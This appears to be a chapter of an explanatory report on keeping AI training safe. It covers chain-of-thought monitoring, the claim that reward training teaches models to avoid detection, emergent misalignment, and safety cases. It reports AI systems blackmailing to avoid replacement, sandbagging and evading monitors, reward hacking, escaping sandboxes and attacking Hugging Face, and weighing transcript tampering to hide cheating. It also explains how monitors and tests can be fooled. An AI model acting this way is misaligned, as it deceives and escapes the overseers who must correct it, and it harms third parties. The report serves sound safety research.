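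Training on outputs can also break the tie the other way. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to keep suspicious statements out of its answers may start keeping them out of its reasoning too. Researchers call this spillover. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that experimenters have observed spillover and that it plausibly matters more than small amounts of accidental grading. In such cases the formula remains correct but the training premise fails, because the formula compares the scores of policies and doesn't describe how a network generalises from one kind of text to another.

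Redwood mentions that a new model could also inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor, even if no grader ever saw its own reasoning, because OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones. Developers can also bring the incentive back through selection. Baum and colleagues point out that a monitor that only chooses among sampled outputs still exerts pressure on the model. If a company discards every version whose reasoning looks bad, it creates an outer loop like the one that taught short-sighted agents to cooperate.

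### Accidental exposure

Developers also have to follow the rule. OpenAI checked its past training runs with a new automated system and discovered that graders had seen the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed across three models: Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes.

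OpenAI offered two main pieces of evidence that the damage was small. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores graders gave, and the models' scores on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

The remaining concern is that the training could suppress rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down only then. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect the change. The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements.

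A small share of a very large training run can still be a lot of training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes. The reviewer guessed that the whole run involved ten trillion tokens (the units of text that models process). If so, and if seeing the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the episodes it scored, then about 1.5 billion tokens were affected. OpenAI replied with experiments in which grading the reasoning had little effect, and nearly all of them had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought that grading might affect rare admissions of bad goals differently.

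### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was optimistic about monitoring before it released Astra. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. The title of another OpenAI post, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, gives a further reason for confidence, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't disguise it, whatever its incentives.

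Both reasons are weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected by OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

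OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the system card, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, also reports lower scores on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model's reasoning reveals less, at least where the monitor relies on that reasoning.

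OpenAI is still investigating, so it is too early to blame spillover or any other single cause. But a rule about graders can't protect monitorability from changes to the model itself. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at OpenAI's use of looped transformers, networks that pass information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

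### The argument that training teaches models not to get caught

Baum and colleagues think the problem goes beyond written reasoning and affects any norm taught by reward. Their example is an email agent that negotiates a deal and must never disclose the private messages it handles. The argument has seven premises:

1. Training shapes a policy only through the reward it assigns to behaviour that it scores.
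2. A reward can teach a norm only as a price for breaking it, and an agent weighs that price against what it would gain.
3. Training charges the price only for violations it notices.
4. Training also rewards finishing tasks, and in some scored episodes the agent can finish only through a violation that goes unnoticed.
5. Agents in use act mostly without being scored, can predict and influence whether anyone would notice a violation, and can face gains larger than any price they learned.
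6. Some norms should hold however much a violation would help with the agent's task.
7. Relying on an agent to keep those norms requires evidence of what it does when nobody would notice, and no such evidence exists today.

If an agent treats the penalty for breaking a norm as its only reason to comply, a large enough gain will outweigh that penalty even when the agent is certain to be caught. If training penalises only the violations that a monitor detects, it penalises neither an agent that always complies nor one that complies only when it would otherwise be caught.

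When training penalises only the misconduct that a monitor notices, rewarding finished tasks favours an agent that complies only when it would otherwise be caught. Suppose closing a deal earns a reward of 1. In 900 of 1,000 scored negotiations, the agent can close the deal honestly. In the other 100, it can close the deal only by disclosing a private message, and the monitor would notice in 80 of them. An agent that never discloses private messages earns 900, while one that discloses them only when the monitor would miss it earns 920.

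Developers can reduce "goal pressure", which is Baum and colleagues' term for the strength of the reward for finishing tasks. If handing a stalled negotiation back to a person earns 0.5, the honest agent earns 900 + 50 = 950 and the other agent earns 900 + 40 + 20 = 960, so the advantage of secret disclosure falls from 20 to 10. But if the agent later faces a much more valuable deal, it may still decide that disclosure is worth the risk.

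Baum and colleagues therefore conclude that developers should not let the agent choose whether to follow the most important norms. For example, a separate program could hold any message to an unauthorised recipient until a person approves it. This works best when the forbidden act requires something developers control, such as access to a file, and less well when the agent could paraphrase a secret in an otherwise ordinary message. If the agent trains with the program in place, training also rewards it for finding the program's gaps.

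### How well the premises hold

Baum and colleagues make two exceptions to the claim that rewards act as prices. The first is training on written examples or on documents that explain the norms, because such training attaches no penalty to a violation. The second is a strict priority order, like the lexical priority proposed for stop commands. Neither approach helps with violations that nobody notices.

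They support the claim with an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who put 16 models in simulated companies where blackmail or leaking documents was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Two models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and the models' reasoning included statements that this was unethical. The scenarios left no harmless way to succeed, so these figures don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use. Later Claude models reportedly score zero on the same test, after training that included documents about their principles and fiction about ethical AI.

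There is stronger evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks anyone is watching. Lynch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 first assess whether its scenario was a test. The model blackmailed in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that the scenario was a test, and in 55.1% where it concluded that the scenario was real. In another study that Baum and colleagues cite, Qi and colleagues trained a model in environments that rewarded cheating. Telling the model that a classifier would review its work raised its rate of concealed cheating from 4% to 19%.

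An incident in July 2026 shows what can happen when agents have no honest way to finish a task. About 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Baum and colleagues recount that an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's targets could not be exploited as intended, and that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received one of these impossible tasks. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed interest in altering their transcripts because they believed the scorer would check them. Apparently nobody had ever implemented that check, so expecting a monitor was enough to make agents consider hiding what they had done.

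### Favouring a policy is not the same as producing it

This does not prove that training will produce an agent that complies only when watched. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this, since their claim is about what training selects for, not which policy a particular run produces.

When two policies earn the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Always complying is simpler than complying only when a monitor would notice misconduct, because the agent never has to work out whether it would be caught. But models can already recognise many tests, and training may favour a policy that reuses this ability. Baum and colleagues add that goal pressure makes the rewards unequal, as in the email example, where the dishonest agent earned more.

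That difference can affect training only if the agent tries the violation. Suppose the email agent discloses a message in one of every 10,000 negotiations where the monitor would miss it. Over 20 such negotiations, the chance that training rewards a disclosure is about 0.2%. Over a million, training rewards about 100 disclosures. A strong habit of complying can therefore keep a short training run from reinforcing the violation, but a long run can still reinforce it.

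*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested how much a model's initial behaviour matters. The study trained 11 language models on simulated conversations adapted from the experiments of Williams and colleagues, in which half of the users gave feedback that a model could game. The training algorithm compared several answers to the same prompt, so it could reinforce only behaviour the model already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues had instead selected the best and worst of 160 conversations, which let rare harmful strategies into the training.

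In the therapy-like conversations, larger models exploited susceptible users less than smaller ones. The larger models earned high rewards in safer ways, perhaps through tone or more personal advice. In the other two settings, which involved risky decisions and politics, larger models exploited users more. So models don't always exploit users when the reward permits it, but safety training doesn't reliably prevent them from doing so. The largest model had 14 billion parameters and each run lasted only 300 steps, so any protection from safety training might not last through the far longer training of frontier models.

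Baum and colleagues also interpret improvements in behaviour more pessimistically than the evidence requires. They cite a study in which training against scheming cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the share of cases in which o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. They argue that such gains should count as better recognition of tests until someone rules out that explanation. But if both figures describe the same episodes, o3 mentioned tests too rarely for those cases to explain most of the drop. It could have recognised other tests without saying so, and the study did find that awareness of being tested reduces covert behaviour. The figures are therefore compatible with either a real improvement in behaviour or better recognition of tests.

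### What tests and interpretability can add

Baum and colleagues go further and argue that tests provide no estimate of how a model behaves when nobody would notice a violation, because recording a violation means noticing it. A failed test still reveals something about the model, but a model may pass because it recognised the test.

How much evidence a passed test provides depends on how well the model recognises tests. Suppose developers think a model is equally likely to be one that always complies or one that complies only when it expects to be caught. If the second kind of model fails to recognise one test in five, and misbehaves in every test it doesn't recognise, its chance of passing 20 independent tests is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Passing all 20 would then lower the probability that the model is of this kind from 50% to about 1%. If the second kind of model recognises every test, it will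 pass them all, so the probability stays at 50%.

Baum and colleagues reply that no test can establish how often a model fails to recognise tests, and that models are getting better at recognising them. But developers have some indirect evidence. In a study Baum and colleagues cite, the best model could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use well above chance, but less reliably than people. Anyone willing to infer from such results that models have a limited ability to recognise tests can learn something when a model passes one, though the inference becomes riskier as models become more capable.

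Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a network, might provide evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour. For example, researchers might find the internal signal a model uses to detect monitoring, then check whether that signal affects its compliance. To validate an interpretability tool, they need models whose motives they already know. If they label models by observed behaviour, the labels can miss models that misbehave only when unwatched, just as behavioural tests can. If they deliberately train models to misbehave only when unwatched, they must assume that the tool also works on models that developed this tendency without deliberate training and may hide it better. Penalising a model for what the tool finds would make the tool another monitor that the model has an incentive to evade.

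*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) took an intermediate approach, using further training to give models contrasting beliefs about what the grader rewards and measuring how their behaviour changed. A model that seeks the grader's approval and one that aims to do the task properly behave alike when the grader rewards good work, but may behave differently once they believe it rewards something else. Baum and colleagues accept that misbehaviour under such conditions is informative, but doubt that good behaviour is, since the model might detect the manipulation.

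### Using many monitors and keeping some back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for more training of this kind. All alignment training relies on proxies for good behaviour, including the human ratings that made chatbots helpful. The post quotes Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, who sees no fundamental reason why training on behaviour should be acceptable and training on a model's internals forbidden. He thinks the answer depends on facts nobody has established yet.

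The post suggests training on strong and varied monitors while reserving others for evaluation. Variety helps if the monitors miss different violations. In the email example, a second monitor that caught 15 of the 20 missed disclosures would cut the reward for secret disclosure from 20 to 5. Three monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss 0.8% if their errors were independent. But monitors built from similar language models may miss the same violations, and training would push the agent toward those.

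A reserved monitor, kept out of training, can reveal whether a model has learned to satisfy the training monitors instead of behaving well. If the training monitors find no cheating but the reserved one flags 5% of episodes, the model probably has. If developers keep retraining until the reserved monitor flags nothing either, it gradually becomes part of the training. Using it once to choose the best of eight models also creates some pressure to evade it, but far less than millions of training updates would.

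The proposal depends partly on how well behaved models are at the start. According to the post, current models are mostly aligned, so further training is more likely to correct their faults than to teach them to scheme. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs, because he thinks it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. OpenAI's rule falls between these positions, since it permits training on outputs but not on reasoning.

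### Cheating that spreads

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in ways that the reward does not favour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. After learning to cheat, the model also became deceptive and committed sabotage. Eshuijs and colleagues add that the misbehaviour appeared both in safety evaluations and in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent.

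Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to wider misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". An analysis of the coding reward would correctly predict the cheating but give no reason to expect lies and sabotage elsewhere.

One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. Anthropic found that this reduced the spread from cheating to other misconduct, while stricter instructions not to cheat increased it. One possible explanation is that cheating teaches a model to disobey only if cheating is banned. If so, banning a behaviour that the monitor often misses could do more harm than permitting it, because each undetected violation would reward disobedience as well as cheating.

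*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the idea with a blunter instruction. Training models on three narrow sets of bad examples normally made them misbehave more widely. When the training prompt told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, the model still learned the narrow bad behaviour, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The method therefore limits the consequences of a flawed reward without fixing the reward. The paper leaves a full explanation of why the method works to future research.

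How far misalignment spreads varies between experiments. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that reward hacking on real coding tasks caused no broad misalignment but did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the effect as ordinary generalisation from training data, rather than attribute a malicious character to the model. On that view, developers might be able to predict the spread by studying the data, which an analysis of rewards leaves out.

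It is also hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind cues in the context, so a model may behave well in standard tests and still misbehave when those cues appear. Developers should therefore also test the model in settings that resemble the training in which it learned to cheat.

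## Safety cases for training frontier models

Each argument so far has covered a single objective, contest or monitor. In a real training run, rewards come from many tasks with their own graders, and staff add and repair tasks during the run. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases, which require someone to argue in advance that a whole run is acceptably safe.

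### The parts of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this system is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe". Its context is the system it covers, where that system will run and for how long. The evidence consists of test results, design records and other facts, and the argument is the reasoning from that evidence to the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

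*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the practice to advanced AI. Developers describe the whole system, including its human reviewers and ordinary software, and list the outcomes they must prevent. They justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the system into parts, and argue that each part is unlikely to cause any of those outcomes alone. Finally, they examine what the parts might do together. The overall claim is that the chance of a catastrophe in a fixed period stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

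The argument connecting evidence to a claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that gives evidence for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument linking the two. At the help desk, the reviewer might read 500 closed tickets and find no errors. If ten of them contained disguised errors and she had a one-in-ten chance of spotting each, she would have a 35% chance of finding nothing. Anyone writing out the argument would have to state how often she spots disguised errors, and others could then check that figure.

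Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about the decision to deploy a system, though they say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training as development. Feakins and colleagues think most work on AI safety cases still starts too late. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the case. They want developers to begin the safety case before building a system and maintain the case until they retire the system.

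### One branch of the argument

Suppose a company wants to show that a planned run does not reward cheating. The context would list the tasks and graders and define cheating. The company could then divide the claim into four smaller ones:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The list includes everything that rewards or selects the model | Training code and records of how staff choose between versions | Staff discard versions whose reasoning looks bad |
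| On every listed task, honest work scores higher than cheating | Attempts by a strong model to cheat each grader | The new model finds a cheat that the older one missed |
| The run uses the tasks and graders that people reviewed | Version records and a freeze on changes | Someone repairs a grader during the run and creates a new loophole |
| Staff will notice and stop any cheating that appears | Drills with planted cheats | Reviewers dismiss a real alert |

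The last column lists defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a premise, a piece of evidence or an inference. Writing them down gives reviewers something to investigate.

A no-incentive argument, such as the one for hiding the model's reasoning from graders, could support the claim about listed tasks. But the company would also need evidence that the graders cannot see the reasoning, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both exposed it to graders by accident.

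Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to check every task. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), the company was creating training environments (the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning) faster than its tools could review them. In April 2026, it froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt much of the review process. It found that more than 10% of the environments it was using had problems, and that some human reviewers had dismissed real problems as false alarms. @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, which summarizes Anthropic's 31 August post disclosing this, adds that the problems included broken tasks and wrong settings as well as reward hacking, so the share of environments that rewarded cheating was probably smaller.

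Such a review can mislead. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 environments reward cheating, software flags 80 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of those alerts. The company repairs the other 60 flagged environments. It can truthfully write that people examined every alert and repaired every fault they confirmed, but 40 environments in the run still reward cheating.

The company could estimate how many faults it missed by planting 50 known ones. If the process finds 30 of these, it catches about 60% of faults. The company repaired 60 real faults, so there were probably about 100 in total, of which it missed about 40. This estimate will be too low if planted faults are easier to find than real ones.

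How much the remaining faults matter depends on what the model learns from them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's own environments that had allowed, or appeared to allow, reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to escape its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attack other systems, alter its own reward function and evade monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models showed comparable behaviour.

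Anthropic concluded from an experiment that a substantial amount of reward hacking during training may teach a model to take harmful actions to complete tasks. The experiment does not show what would happen if only 40 of 1,000 environments were faulty. A developer might therefore make the weaker claim that the run does not reward cheating often enough to teach it, but would need evidence about how much cheating a run can reward before the model learns to cheat.

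Monitoring during a training run can catch some of what the review misses. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing comments to a "reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to pile up warnings and qualifications because this increased a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing.

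### How much weight incentives can bear

Clymer and colleagues divide safety arguments into four main categories. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that safeguards would stop it from doing so. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause harm but will not, and a deference argument is based on the judgment of AI advisers who are at least as credible as human experts.

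A control argument assumes that some systems will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe, so a proof that they have no incentive to do so does not strengthen it. Such a proof can support a trustworthiness argument, but only if the trained system behaves as the analysis of its objective predicts.

Clymer and colleagues discuss incentive arguments in a separate part of their appendix. Of the sixteen arguments they rate in the main text, none gets full marks on all three criteria: practicality, maximum strength and use with very powerful systems. Arguments based on monitoring, reasoning that the model writes out, and testbeds rank highest.

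OpenAI gives incentives a similarly small role. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), it explains that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. It depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. If these safeguards work, a flaw in the argument that a training run does not reward cheating should matter less.

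### What OpenAI requires before a run

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new standards caused significant costs and delays. In late September, OpenAI published guidelines that ask developers to write a structured safety case before starting reinforcement learning on a frontier model.

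The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the evidence requested in the guidelines. AI agents and people should review the training data, and developers should adjust graders to penalise models that exploit their environment. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders should not see the model's reasoning.

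Because graders can penalise only the exploits they detect, the case would also need an estimate of how many they miss.

Several senior managers must review the safety case, and each can veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist among them. The research leaders in charge of a run are responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should reflect this. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, because its faults could spread that way.

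The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but models can pick up a habit of cheating earlier in training, as the *Countdown-Code* experiments showed. Decisions at one stage affect the others, which is why Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages. The November account does cover deployment, requiring one safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees and another before its public release. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" review and oversee these decisions, but the account doesn't require them to.

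The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines a large improvement but doesn't think even full compliance would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up, because otherwise an effective sandbox could make a model's behaviour look better than it is. He would also give the board and technical staff vetoes. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard.

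OpenAI also tested its new monitoring on a recording of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it built the system.

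On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A safety case that relied only on the network barrier would have failed, but the monitor limited the damage.

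### Anthropic's risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which make a similar argument about its models. The first, a pilot in 2025, concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains in its review that the report also defined which future models the conclusion would cover. Under the policy it adopted in 2026, Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the policy describes comprehensive outside review as a goal.

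An outside reviewer can question a report's inferences as well as its facts. In its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR objected to the use of survey answers, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated responses to similar surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A model that cannot replace researchers might still accelerate their work dangerously, and an argument only about replacement would leave that risk unaddressed.

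METR wrote one version of this review for the report as it stood in late April and another that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR did the same for an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6. Outside criticism is more useful when the developer can still revise the case.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in the post *Anthropic Risk Report*. In a later post, Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned a risk report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. These two judgments are compatible, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But readers who accept the conclusion because METR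 affirmed it need to know how independent METR's judgment is.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. AI companies do give it free access to their models, which it also needs for its own research. When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could publish.

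In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let an outside evaluation company, Apollo Research, assess four claims: that training "did not incentivize subversion", that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, versions saved during training, training data and records of changes to training.

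Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from the reports. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo is allowed to say where these limits weaken its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

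### The incentives of the people who write the case

The people who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may game the case. Suppose approval is worth 1 to a team, and delaying it by another month to look for faults reduces that value by 0.3. There is a 20% chance that the plan has a serious fault, and such a fault leads to an incident half the time. If an incident reduces the team's payoff by P, its expected payoff is 1 − 0.1P if it skips the search and 0.7 if it searches and repairs any fault. The team therefore searches only if P is above 3, even if an incident would do far more harm to the public.

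OpenAI's guidelines are meant to raise P by holding research leaders responsible. But a higher P gives those leaders more reason to classify an incident as minor or keep it out of the record. The guidelines partly counter this by asking developers to store agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter, though someone still has to search the transcripts and decide what counts as an incident.

Adding reviewers with vetoes does not always help. One careful reviewer might miss a fatal flaw 50% of the time. If three reviewers each read less carefully because they expect the others to catch mistakes, each might miss it 80% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is then 0.8³, or about 51%. Reviewers from the same company may also share blind spots or an interest in approving the run.

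Pressure to release models can make warnings easy to dismiss. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to run as quickly as possible to meet the release schedule. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. A formal safety case would have given these employees a place to record their objections, though the executives could still have approved the case.

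Critics also need to feel safe raising concerns. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that their dismissal could discourage others from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Even if OpenAI did dismiss them for breaking those rules, employees who are unsure which disclosures are allowed may say less to outside reviewers.

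OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation therefore shows that OpenAI will sometimes hold back a model, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do with a profitable and popular model whose safety case was weak.

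Competition puts similar pressure on whole companies, because a company that spends longer on its safety case may fall behind a rival that does not. OpenAI's leaders have proposed common standards that would require every company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models exceed an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Without enforcement, a company could still gain by approving its own weak case.

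### When a safety case makes people less careful

A safety case can also mislead people who don't intend to deceive anyone. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. The review concluded that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the fire hazard and prevented the loss.

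Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm what their authors already believe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly worries that writing safety cases harms people's judgment, and would rather developers concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence about risks throughout a system's development. The Nimrod inquiry supports both sides, since the aircraft's safety case gave false assurance and a better one could have saved the aircraft.

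Evidence can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Test results for the classifiers could have been accurate throughout without applying to those conversations. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August risk report. Regular reports can therefore correct false confidence, though this one appeared about fifteen months after the gap began.

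A safety measure that works can still increase total risk if it encourages people to use a system more, or in riskier ways. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious incident on each task and performs 10,000 tasks a month, so the company expects one incident a month. A new monitor reduces the chance to 1 in 50,000. Reassured, the company assigns the agent 100,000 tasks a month and now expects two incidents. Total risk could also rise if the company kept the number of tasks fixed but gave the agent access to more sensitive systems.

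One reply is that the extra work has value, and ten times as much useful work may justify twice as many incidents if the company can repair the damage and no single incident could be catastrophic. Another is that a good safety case limits such expansion. The threshold Clymer and colleagues propose applies to the total risk over a fixed period, so the company could not keep relying on a case written for 10,000 tasks a month once it ran many more. They also recommend that auditors keep checking the case and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it.

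In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, argues that companies should not depend on fixing problems after releasing a system, because this guarantees periodic failures. He describes a culture of "extreme confidence" and wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough overlapping safeguards that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

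## Why the arguments fail and how far they can be trusted

Overlapping arguments, like overlapping safeguards, protect people only if one mistake cannot defeat them all, so anyone who combines them needs to know where each is weak.

### Eight arguments compared

| Case | Form of argument | What it establishes if its premises hold | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | A payment cancels the effect of a press on the agent's expected score | The agent gives up no task value to change the chance of a press | Coverage: it may still neglect the switch, or press it after bad luck |
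| Reward tampering | No path in a causal diagram runs from the decision through the reward function to the score | The agent gains nothing by using the reward function as a means | Model: the diagram may lack an arrow |
| Learning a goal while acting | What the agent learns depends only on facts it cannot change | The agent gains nothing by steering which goal it learns | Coverage: it may manipulate people to satisfy the goal it has learned |
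| Accurate prediction | An honest report gets the best expected score | The predictor gains nothing by lying | Model: the forecast may change the outcome |
| Immediate rewards | Later rewards have no weight in the objective | No plan that gives up reward now for more later is worthwhile | Training: an outer loop may select for long-run effects |
| Contests | No player can gain by departing alone from an honest equilibrium | Honesty wins at equilibrium | Training: the players may not reach the equilibrium |
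| Monitoring | The reward does not depend on the model's reasoning | The model gains nothing by disguising its reasoning | Training: habits learned from graded answers may spread to the reasoning |
| Safety cases | Evidence supports each part of a larger claim | The whole training run is acceptably safe | Coverage: reviewers may miss faulty tasks |

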